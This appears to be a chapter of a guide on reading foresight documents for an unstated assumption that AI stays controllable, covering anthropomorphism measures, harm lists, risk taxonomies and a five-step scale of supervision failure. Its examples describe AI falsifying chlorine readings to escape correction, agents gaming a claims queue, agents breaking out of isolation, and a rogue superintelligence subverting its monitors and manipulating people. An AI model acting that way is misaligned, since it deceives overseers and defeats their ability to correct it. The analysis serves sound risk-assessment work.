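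Sentence 9 is still unresolved, and it matters most of the three because it is the only one of the ten about supervision. It combines a passive with an abstract noun, so the reader doesn't learn who oversees the agents or what that person could do about sentence 10. Poudyal lists what a real relationship of responsibility needs, including someone responsible, an expected action, a standard, and a consequence if nobody meets the standard. Sentence 9 has none of these. Similarly, the phrase "responsible AI" or its variant "responsible GenAI" appears 83 times in the 366 titles and abstracts that Poudyal examined, usually without any indication of who is responsible for what.

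AI does as it is told both as an instrument and as an obedient actor, so you can tell almost nothing from the balance between them about whether the document assumes control. The more useful evidence is whether it includes any departing actors. Sentence 10 describes one, an agent that pursues its own score at the port's expense, and the reader can then check whether the conclusions take it into account. If that sentence were missing, the other nine would be a cue that the document assumes AI will stay controllable.

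Finding no mention of disobedient AI in a hundred-page report is much better evidence that the authors assume AI will stay controllable than finding none in a two-page summary. Suppose that authors who have disobedient AI in mind mention it in one out of every fifty sentences about AI. The chance that they don't mention it in ten such sentences is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so its absence from a short text means little. For 200 sentences, the chance is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The one in fifty is an invented figure, and real authors tend to group such sentences in one section, which makes long gaps more likely than this calculation suggests. Even so, the absence is stronger evidence in a longer text.

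### AnthroScore and human-like wording

Sorting by hand is slow, and an automated measure might look like a substitute. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of how far a text presents a thing as if it were human. It relies on English using "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things.

The program finds each sentence that mentions the thing in question, such as "the system", and replaces the mention with a blank. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill the blank. The program adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns, does the same for the non-human ones, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

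*A* = ln (*P*(human) / *P*(non-human))

A score of 0 means a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The score of a whole text is the average over its sentences. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.12, "she" 0.03 and "it" 0.05 for the sentence "The scheduling agent decides which ships to unload first". The ratio is 0.15 to 0.05, or 3, so the score is about 1.1. If a second sentence, "The port bought the scheduling agent in 2031", has a ratio of 1 to 50, its score is about −3.9, and the average for the two sentences is −1.4.

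Cheng and colleagues validated the measure against human judgement. Two of them marked 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not, without seeing the scores. After two rounds they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sentences marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. Sentences about actual people scored far higher than sentences about technology. The team also compared the scores with counts from an established word-counting program. As expected, high-scoring sentences contained more words about emotion, the body and perception, but low-scoring ones contained more words about cognition. The team suspects this is because the program's cognition category includes words like "but", "if" and "not", which are common in scientific prose.

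The human judges applied a definition with three parts: feeling emotion or pain, acting on one's surroundings, and thinking or holding beliefs. The definition doesn't include disobedience, and sentences can score high without it. One high-scoring sentence describes a system that must decide whether to admit or reject each incoming computing job, and which server to put it on. "Decide" is a human-like verb, but the system is only doing the job its designers gave it. A statement that large language models don't actually think also scored high, so even denying that AI is like a person can raise the score. "Fool" is among the verbs most typical of high scores, but in one of the examples it describes attackers fooling algorithms, rather than AI deceiving people.

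AnthroScore can also miss a failure of control described in mechanical language, such as "The process kept running after the shutdown command." And it only scores sentences that mention the AI, so it would skip a claim of control like "Human oversight is maintained throughout."

Later work has made the measure easier to interpret and applied it to other kinds of text, but it still measures human-likeness. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above 0. By that rule, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The threshold deserves some caution because the 2024 validation compared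 sentences above and below each sample's average (−3.28 in one and 1.32 in the other), which does not establish 0 as the dividing line.

Other researchers have applied AnthroScore to public discussion of language models in health (*AI as We Describe It*, 2025) and to 1,101 people's descriptions of a chatbot they had just used (*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2025). Two further adaptations measure whether a text sounds as if a person wrote it. *HumT DumT* (2025) compares how well "he said" or "she said" fits a passage with how well "it said" does, and *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) scores the output of AI systems. Neither would help with a foresight document, because the aim there is to check how the document describes AI.

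Experimental evidence also suggests that human-like wording does little to change readers' views on control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American participants articles about AI with the same content in either human-like or neutral wording. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. The wording made no substantial difference to their answers, but views did change in a separate group that read explicit warnings about the dangers of AI. The experiment had 815 usable responses and covered only one reading session, so repeated exposure might still have an effect. Still, the result fits the advice to judge a sentence by what it claims about AI rather than by how lifelike its verbs are.

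### The word "agent"

The word "agent" is the most common false sign that a document from 2025 or 2026 treats AI as more than a tool. The word is now common in business foresight and makes AI the subject of many sentences. A consultant who would have written "accountants use software to reconcile the accounts" a few years ago now writes "agents reconcile the accounts overnight". The software does more steps by itself, but the accountants still get the accounts they wanted. A reader who took every active verb as a sign of independence would wrongly conclude that the consultant had started thinking about control.

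Part of the confusion is that "agent" has several meanings. In philosophy, an agent is usually a being that acts on its own intentions. In business, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of someone else, like a travel agent. Economists have written a lot about agents who serve themselves at their clients' expense, but people who hire a travel agent mostly expect to get the holiday they asked for. Business foresight tends to use the word in this second sense, with the same expectation that the agent will do what it was asked to do.

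Poudyal's figures show that writers can repeatedly describe AI as acting without believing that it is independent. AI was the actor named most often in the titles and abstracts, with 2,050 mentions against 1,385 for students and 25 for AI providers and developers. No sentence explicitly made AI responsible for anything, and the only one that linked AI with accountability said that AI is not accountable. This is only an analogy for foresight documents, because the figures come from academic papers and concern responsibility rather than obedience.

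"Autonomous" is misleading in the same way. It usually means that a system works for a long time without supervision, which belongs in the capability entry of the document record. But if the port's agents work unattended for a month, its plans depend much more on the agents following instructions than if a clerk approved every booking. A document that describes many autonomous agents that follow instructions may therefore depend more on the premise that AI will stay controllable than one that describes AI only as software people use.

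The word "tool" can also mislead in the opposite direction. The sentence "Our AI tools sometimes delete files that nobody asked them to delete" describes AI as a departing actor, even though it uses the word "tools".

### The tool view, stated and defended

Some authors call AI a tool and defend that view. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

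Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The worry is that greater capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment. They themselves doubt that alignment can do much to prevent a loss of control, and want to limit the power that systems get instead.

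"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI mostly with methods from other branches of engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use. Monitors alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and the principle of "least privilege" gives it access only to what its task requires. The paper opposes having a person approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the company would lose out to less careful rivals. It also expects markets to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially viable. In its example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail commercially long before anyone trusted it with something important. The paper treats deceptive AI as an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment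 as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely much more on the correction part of the controllability premise than on the alignment part. Their essay also shows why the label "tool" cannot settle the question. It discusses a robot that breaks the law to fetch paperclips and an agent that copies itself to escape, and neither fits a view of AI as purely an instrument. If the essay's descriptions of AI were sorted by grammatical role, several would show AI as an actor departing from what people intended, each with a reason why people could cope with it.

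The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The reply agrees that control methods are valuable, but considers them most suitable for an early stage, when AI is close to human level. It grants that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed minimally intelligent and did not act like an agent, but doubts that AI will stay that way. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people as a result.

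The AI Futures Project compares cybersecurity with espionage to explain why control would then fail. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders know which of their systems are on their side, and because most attackers have limited resources. An intelligence service can't count on either, so however good its security, it still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy. Their loyalty, the equivalent of alignment, is therefore a central concern. The group similarly argues that using AI to defend against AI provides no defence if both the attacking and defending systems are misaligned.

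The group also disputes that companies will be careful, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Its example is a major social network's AI, which started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that hadn't been adequately tested. This weakens the argument that badly behaved systems will fail before they matter, although a chatbot that posts offensive messages is very different from one that nobody can switch off.

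The disagreement about control is therefore largely about how capable AI will become, and how soon. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two sides wrote together, describes their differences similarly. One side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps through superintelligence, and the other expects gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly support either side. The agents escaped the isolation meant to limit their access, which is a bad sign for least privilege, but people eventually noticed and stopped them. The agents also misbehaved during a test, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor would want problems to appear, but the test did damage outside the laboratory.

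A document can reject the view that AI is only a tool without rejecting the policy advice that comes with it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on an online forum, calls the idea of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

If a foresight document openly makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the reader should record it as a stated premise, along with the reasons given. If the document only cites their essay, or calls AI "a normal technology" in passing, it's worth checking whether the argument covers the document's scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, but not superintelligent, and say they don't know what comes after it. A defence scenario, or one in which AI surpasses human experts at everything by 2045, would need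 an argument of its own.

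## Checking what goes wrong in the scenarios and who causes it

The third check is to list everything that goes wrong in the scenarios and work out who or what causes it. A foresight document can describe AI as an obedient tool throughout and still be full of disasters, because criminals steal with it, hostile governments attack with it, and companies install it badly. If people could prevent every harm on the list by behaving better, the document probably assumes that AI will stay controllable.

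### The harm list

Go through the scenarios one at a time and write down every harm, including near misses and harms that appear only in a timeline, box or table. Record three things about each:

- who or what causes it;
- whether whoever caused it meant it to happen;
- what would have prevented it.

The first two entries should follow the text, so if the text gives no cause, the entry is "not stated". The third often needs some inference, because few authors explain how anyone could have avoided the accidents in their scenarios. Marking inferred entries lets a second reader check them.

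Here is a harm list for an invented scenario about a regional water company in 2036, where AI agents run the pumps and add chlorine to the water:

| | Harm | Cause | Intended? | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extortionists use AI to find a weak point in the pumps and shut them down | Criminals | Yes | Better security |
| 2 | A foreign government spreads AI-made videos of poisoned reservoirs | Hostile state | Yes | Deterrence, a quick rebuttal |
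| 3 | A contractor installs a dosing agent without testing it, and the water makes people ill | Careless firm | No | Testing |
| 4 | The control room stops reading the agents' logs and misses a leak for a month | Careless staff | No | Reading the logs |
| 5 | Several companies' agents bid for the same reserves in a drought, and bills double | Competition between companies | No | Rules for the whole market |
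| 6 | "Interruptions to supply become more common" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The next step is to cross out each harm that would not happen if everyone in the scenario were honest and careful. This removes the first four. The doubled bills stay, because each company behaved reasonably and its agents did what it wanted. The interruptions have no stated cause, so they can't count as evidence either way. Nothing on the list involves an AI system doing something that a careful operator tried and failed to stop.

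### Entity, intent and timing

Anyone comparing several documents will need fixed categories for causes, and there is a published set to borrow from. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications of AI risk. Their causal taxonomy sorts each risk by three variables:

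- *Entity* is whoever causes the risk by a decision or action, either people or an AI system. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction between the two, and unclear cases.
- *Intent* is whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). "Other" means that the source doesn't specify.
- *Timing* is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. "Other" means both, or not specified.

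Each risk gets exactly one value for each variable. A fraudster's use of a cloned voice, for example, would be human, intentional and post-deployment. These are the shares in the latest version:

| Variable | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

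(The entity shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and one passage of the article gives the human share as 37%. The 30% is simply what the other two intent shares leave over.)

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. Three authors each coded a portion of the risks and consulted the team where necessary. They coded each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer intentions. Nobody has yet tested whether people outside the team would choose the same codes. The shares also change as the database grows. MIT Sloan reported shares of 51% for AI and 34% for humans from an earlier version. The December 2025 version alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

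These percentages count entries in lists and don't measure how likely or serious the risks are, which the database doesn't record. People who classify AI risks name AI systems as the cause about as often as they name people, so a foresight document with thirty harms, none of them caused by AI, leaves out a lot of what those classifications include. This comparison is rough, because a classification is supposed to be complete, whereas a scenario is a single story.

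A document can have AI in the "entity" column without having considered a failure of control. The database also covers AI systems that produce toxic text, give false information or work less well for some groups of people, and an attentive operator could correct many of these faults. To tell correctable faults apart from misbehaviour that continues despite correction, the reader still needs the column for what would have prevented the harm.

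The intent variable is hard to code for misaligned systems. The agents in the benefits office, for example, closed difficult claims unread to keep the queue short. One coder might choose "intentional" because closing claims was an expected outcome of the goal the agents had learned, while another might choose "unintentional" because the managers didn't want claims closed that way. A codebook can avoid this problem by recording what the operator intended, since the controllability premise is about whether operators get what they intend.

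### Misuse, accident and structure

The MIT categories describe causes, but a planner also wants to know what to change. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. It defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding its surroundings. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes people's circumstances, including their incentives, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended.

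Their historical example of structural risk is Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis into a war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but building better trains would not have removed this risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risk by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse would mean changing a malicious person's motives or their access to AI. Preventing an accident would mean making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. With structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what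 set it off.

One event can have several kinds of cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A harm list that gave only "vision system failed" or "careless engineers" as the cause would leave out this pressure. When a document describes a similar chain of events, the entry should include every cause the document mentions.

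If only criminals, hostile states and careless firms cause harm in a document's scenarios, this suggests that the document assumes AI will stay controllable. The criminals and hostile states get what they want from their AI, and the word "careless" implies that a careful firm would have too. In all three cases, people cause the problem and the AI remains correctable.

A list of scenarios that includes structural risks can be just as strong a sign that the document assumes AI will stay controllable. A document can analyse arms races and market pressure very well while assuming that every AI system does what its operators want. The railways ran as their operators wished, and so do the bidding agents in the water company's drought. But if pressure leads companies to deploy systems that nobody can correct, the entry should include both the pressure and the failure.

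Harm from a misaligned system counts as an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, since the system behaves in unintended ways. The usual remedy for accidents is better engineers, but that won't help if even the most patient, competent and cautious engineers can't make a system do what they intend. A chapter on accidents may therefore cover misalignment or only careless work, so the reader again has to check what would have prevented the harm.

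Carelessness is also hard to classify. In the comments on an online forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader thinks the post's author is worried about AI catastrophes caused by negligence rather than intent, which would fall between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replies that "accident" already allows for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The harm list doesn't need to settle this, but for a careless firm it should record whether the text says or implies that care would have been enough to prevent the harm.

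### Five steps from prompted AI to resistance

Knowing who caused a harm doesn't tell the reader how far supervision worked at the time. The five-step scale below adds that. Each example is about chlorine at the invented water company:

1. *AI takes no action unprompted.* An engineer asks a model how much chlorine a reservoir needs, but mistypes the reservoir's volume. She sets the dose herself, and it is too high.
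2. *AI acts with supervision.* An agent sets the dose every hour. One night it chooses too high a dose, and the engineer on duty sees the reading and corrects it before the water leaves the plant.
3. *People neglect supervision.* The agent is usually right, so the engineers have stopped looking at the readings. Too much chlorine goes into the water for a week before anyone notices.
4. *People try to supervise, and fail.* The engineers study every reading, but the agent makes 40,000 small adjustments a day across hundreds of valves. Nobody can see that together they send over-chlorinated water to one village.
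5. *The system works against supervision.* The company rewards the agent for low bacteria counts. Engineers reduce the dose whenever a chlorine reading is high, so the agent learns to alter the readings before they reach the control room.

Each harm gets a step, and each scenario gets the highest step that any of its harms reaches. In the water company's harm list, the extortion and the fake videos are at step one if people direct the AI throughout. The bidding agents are at step two because they act for companies that supervise them, and those companies get the bids they want. The untested dosing agent and the unread logs are at step three, the highest step that any harm on the list reaches.

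The choice between steps three and four depends on whether the harm would still have happened if the people responsible had done their jobs thoroughly. The choice between steps four and five depends on whether the system did anything to make supervision fail.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists ways to lose control that are useful practice for placing harder cases. Step three covers regulators who relax the rules after an accident-free period that may have been luck, and managers who know they should switch a system off but won't because it earns money. If a hospital or power grid depends on the system so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on, the case is closer to step four. Step four covers a system that acts faster than its controllers can respond, and one whose tests can't distinguish the goal its developers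 wanted from the one it learned. A system that tampers with the login procedure so that its real controller looks like an imposter is at step five.

The paper also describes a system that refuses a command because obeying would put the plant in a dangerous state. Even if the system is right, it is resisting supervision, so it belongs at step five. The scale measures whether people can correct the system, and this case would also surprise a planner who expects that they can.

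### Why documents stop at step three

Step three, in which staff stop checking the AI's work, is realistic. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with an AI system's help. People were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably.

Foresight documents often stop at step three, though. Neither the dangers that the World Economic Forum emphasises nor the Department of Health and Social Care's reworded security axis includes a system that rejects correction. Stopping at step three is convenient because the solution is obvious from the problem. If the staff stopped checking, the company can train them, audit them or put somebody in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly observe that focusing on the person who misused a technology, or the system that failed, leads to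 measures such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for those responsible.

Even a disaster at step three can depend on the assumption that AI is controllable. If weak oversight caused the disaster, strong oversight would presumably have prevented it, which means that the system was correctable. A frightening chapter about AI that nobody was watching may therefore lead readers to think that the document took loss of control seriously when it didn't. Readers can look instead for a scenario in which people are watching the AI and still can't prevent the disaster.

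Neglect can turn into a problem that more diligence won't fix. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If the decline continued for twenty years, a hospital that told its doctors to check every diagnosis could find that they no longer knew how. A long scenario that starts at step three may therefore end at step four, and should get a separate entry for each period if the text describes the change.

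### How the steps relate to loss of control

Passive loss of control covers parts of steps three and four. A scenario belongs at step three if people could still supervise the AI but have no incentive to, and at step four if they can no longer follow its decisions. Active loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, belongs at step five.

The *International AI Safety Report* separates active loss of control that somebody designed or instructed from the unintended kind, which it says researchers have paid most attention to. The difference matters because a system that resists supervision may be following someone's orders. Suppose a criminal releases an agent built to hide from the police and copy itself when they find it. The police would place it at step five, but it is doing what the criminal wants, so a document could include this scenario and still assume that AI obeys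 its operators. The entry for cause distinguishes this case from one in which an agent hides from its own developer.

Published scales of loss of control mostly measure how bad the result is and how hard it is to undo, rather than what goes wrong and who causes it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence, and divided them into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The team used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes and warned that the boundaries are not exact.

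An event of low degree can be at a high step, and vice versa. If the water company's engineers catch the altered chlorine readings by lunchtime, the event is only a deviation, but it is at step five. If every power company on a continent neglects its agents and the grid fails for a month, the damage could be as great as in a bounded loss of control, but the harm is at step three. So a document can describe a catastrophe and still assume that AI is controllable, while one that clearly describes even a small act of resistance does not.

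Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) comes closer to the five steps. He first separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", then divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. Accidental cases include a society that has depended on AI for so long that it can't agree to switch it off, and groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene. These fall at steps three and four. In adversarial cases, which fall at step five, a system deliberately undermines human control. Gruetzemacher separates the two types because they need different responses. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidental cases because the process stops when the connections that drive it are broken. An adversary adapts to each response, so people need a series of escalating measures.

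Step four doesn't require misalignment. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions might still occasionally happen and could trigger a loss of control in a society that had given AI enough access and resources. An author who is certain that alignment will work may have ruled out step five, but still needs a reason to rule out step four.

### Checking the recommendations

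A document's advice can show what its authors think could go wrong, sometimes better than the scenarios do. For each recommendation, ask whether it would still help if the operators were diligent and the system misbehaved anyway. Here are some measures that the author of the water company scenario might propose:

| Measure | Would it help if the system misbehaved under diligent operators? |
|---|---|
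| Train engineers to read the logs | No, they already read them |
| Prosecute people who attack the pumps | No |
| Require suppliers to test agents before sale | Only if the tests reveal the behaviour |
| Have an engineer approve every change of dose | Only if she sees true readings and can judge them |
| Fit a mechanical valve that limits the dose, whatever the agent orders | Yes |
| Keep enough staff to run the plant by hand | Yes, if they can disconnect the agents |

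If every answer is "no", that is a stronger cue than the harm list alone that the document assumes AI will stay controllable, because neither the story nor the advice allows for a system that people can't correct. If some answers are "yes", the plan would still work under at least some failures of control, whether or not it was written with them in mind. For example, the company might have fitted the valve because of worn pumps and kept the staff because of storms.

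The measures that pass tend to limit what a system can do rather than improve how people behave around it. Stix and colleagues recommend several such limits, partly because so little is known about which capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They would consider where a system is deployed, which resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they favour least privilege. They also say that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions, so a limit that any member of staff can lift would count as "only if".

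Some recommendations might save money while the agents obey but would make things worse if the agents misbehaved. Examples are connecting the agents to every pump in the region, dismissing the night shift and removing the manual controls. The notes should mark these separately from measures that just don't help, because they show where the document's advice depends most on the AI staying controllable.

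### The upper steps in a real scenario set

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota published in 2026, uses all five steps. It varies three things: how fast AI capabilities grow (five levels), whether people can control AI (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). From the 30 possible combinations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios for 2030. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that roughly matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that vastly exceeds them.

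| Scenario | Can people control the AI? | Main dangers | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Yes | Cyberattacks, bioweapons and manipulation by people using AI | 2 |
| Precarious Precipice (advanced AI, below AGI) | Mostly | Misuse, accidents in critical systems, people losing their say in decisions | 4 |
| Hypercompetition (two or more ASIs) | Yes | War between the ASIs' owners | 2 |
| Hyperpower (one ASI) | Yes | Tyranny by whoever controls it | 2 |
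| Rogue ASI | No | Disempowerment or extinction of humanity | 5 |

The steps in the last column are an interpretation of the scenarios and are not part of the CIGI report. Readers can tell little about control from the size of a disaster. In "Hyperpower", for example, a small group rules the world permanently, but its AI obeys it, so the scenario stays at step two. "Rogue ASI" is clearly at step five. People use other AI systems to control the most capable ones, but the most capable systems detect and subvert the controls. A rogue system then uses jobs, threats and persuasion to get people to act for it in the physical world.

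"Precarious Precipice" is harder to score. In the narrative, some countries suffer local catastrophes after hastily adopting unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, which is step three. The list of security risks adds unanticipated interactions among agents, especially in critical systems. Careful operators might also fail to anticipate these, which justifies step four. The assumptions also mention a potential loss of control of agents with unpredictable goals, which could mean step five, but it never happens in the narrative.

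The same scenario also shows why a label such as "controllable" needs checking. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's controllability variable covers only whether a system does what its user intends. They warn that such systems may still, taken together, push people out of economic and political decisions. Passive loss of control can therefore happen in the scenarios they call controllable, and a reader who searched only the "uncontrollable" scenario would miss it.

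Four of the five scenarios have controllable or mostly controllable AI, but the set as a whole doesn't assume that AI will stay controllable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if one arrives soon. They still adopt it as a stated premise in two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, and to make explicit that controllability is a "fundamental premise" of current efforts to build such systems safely. They chose the controllable versions of the slower futures because weaker systems seem easier to control, and because reliable ones spread faster and so create more opportunities for misuse. That leaves no scenario devoted to moderately capable systems that nobody can control, the same kind of future that the Centre for Future Generations deleted.

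The recommendations depend to different degrees on the ASI being controllable. For "Hyperpower", the report proposes checks and balances to stop a single faction from taking over the ASI, which would be little use if the ASI took no orders from any faction. For "Rogue ASI", it proposes international cooperation to stop anyone from building such a system, ways of detecting one early, and emergency plans to isolate or destroy its data centre or, if necessary, shut down the internet. These measures are meant for a system that misbehaves, so they pass the check, though Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late once a rogue ASI could outthink humanity. Someone who used only "Hyperpower" in a workshop would get advice that depends almost entirely on control.

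In "Rogue ASI," some cautious companies build safe or well-contained systems, but reckless competitors overtake them. If every company had been cautious, perhaps nobody would have built the rogue system. The caution that would have helped was deciding not to build it, because even the best methods of control failed once it existed. The check on recommendations is about the people operating a system, so the scenario stays at step five, with competition as a further cause, instead of being classed as a harm caused by careless firms.

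### The case for concentrating on misuse

An author might answer that there is much better evidence for misuse by people than for AI escaping control, and that planners with little time should concentrate on misuse. Incident data gives this argument a good deal of support. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the MIT categories to reported incidents, tags 51% of them as intentionally caused. Of the 426 incidents in its category for malicious actors and misuse, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These incidents have real victims, and a bank or police force would be wrong to prepare for rogue superintelligence before voice-cloning fraud.

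Another incident count appears to show the opposite. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents (about 71%), people as the cause of 281, and something else as the cause of 8. This doesn't refute the objection, because the database counts AI as the cause when a system generates harmful content. That category can include many ordinary errors, and we learn little from it about whether anyone could correct them. Neither count was designed to measure failures of control.

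Incident records have another limitation that matters more for foresight. They cover only systems that already exist and incidents that someone has noticed. Fraud victims usually find out that their money has gone, but if a system at step five succeeds in hiding what it does, nobody can report it, at least for a while. The records therefore probably undercount such cases by more than they undercount fraud. Nobody knows how much more, and an absence of reports is not evidence of hidden resistance. But for a scenario set in 2040, the number of scams in today's records is weak evidence of whether people will be able to correct AI systems. Direct evidence on that question is thin and disputed, though the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can cause harm outside a laboratory without anyone telling them to.

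Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue from the stakes instead. They write that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for AGI or ASI, even if the chance of it arriving within five years were only 5%. This is a reasonable argument for a national security service, which exists partly to prepare for unlikely disasters, but it's weaker for a water company that couldn't do much about a superintelligence. The modest harms at steps four and five, like the altered chlorine readings, are more relevant to the company, and it can guard against them with inexpensive measures such as a mechanical valve.

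Better evidence for misuse is a reason to give it more pages, but it doesn't make advice safe if the advice depends on AI staying controllable. An author who wants to focus on misuse can say so in the scope note: "We cover deliberate misuse because the evidence for it is strongest, and we have not examined whether our advice would hold if operators could not correct their systems." That note explains why the document attributes harm only to criminals, hostile states and careless firms, and a reader should record it as an exclusion, with the reason given.

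## Deciding whether a silence is an assumption

Authors who leave loss of control out of a document can say so in a scope note. Without such a note, the reader has to judge by what is missing. The document may have no difference in control between scenarios, no AI that departs from its instructions, and no harm that careful people couldn't have prevented. Each of these absences suggests that the document assumes AI will stay controllable, but a document that doesn't need that assumption can have all three.

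Three cues are weaker evidence when they share a single cause, as they often do. Suppose each cue is twice as likely in a document that rests on the premise as in one that does not (an invented figure). Three independent cues would turn even odds into 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If all three come from the choice of subject, they count about as much as one cue, which gives a probability of 0.67.

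### Five other explanations

Authors may say nothing about control for reasons other than taking it for granted:

- *A narrow question.* A study of how many electricians data centres will need can reach its answer without considering whether the AI inside them follows instructions.
- *A short horizon.* A paper about the next 18 months may only need to consider systems that people already know how to correct.
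- *Weak supposed capabilities.* If the AI only drafts letters, a clerk can throw the bad ones away.
- *The client's brief.* A ministry may have told its consultants to leave safety to another team.
- *A considered judgement left out for space.* The authors may have discussed control, concluded that it would hold, and cut the discussion to get the document down to twenty pages.

If a document doesn't discuss control because its question is narrow, its horizon is short or the AI it considers is weak, its conclusions may not depend on AI staying controllable. A client's brief or a shortage of space only explains the omission. The conclusions may still depend on control, so readers still need to check them, even if the client ruled the subject out. The client's identity is also relevant, since Chatham House observes that policy assumptions tend to serve the interests of particular groups.

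### How much a silence is worth

Historians have a similar problem when a chronicler doesn't mention an event he should have known about. If they infer that the event never happened, they call this an argument from silence. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) reviews John Lange's 1966 work on these arguments. Lange took three conditions for such an argument from handbooks of historical method: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one.

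Foresight documents rarely meet the second condition, because a handful of scenarios can't include everything that might happen. Some parts of a document come closer than others. A table headed "Main risks from AI to 2040" is meant to be fairly complete, so leaving out loss of control there is better evidence of an assumption than leaving it out of a two-page story about a hospital.

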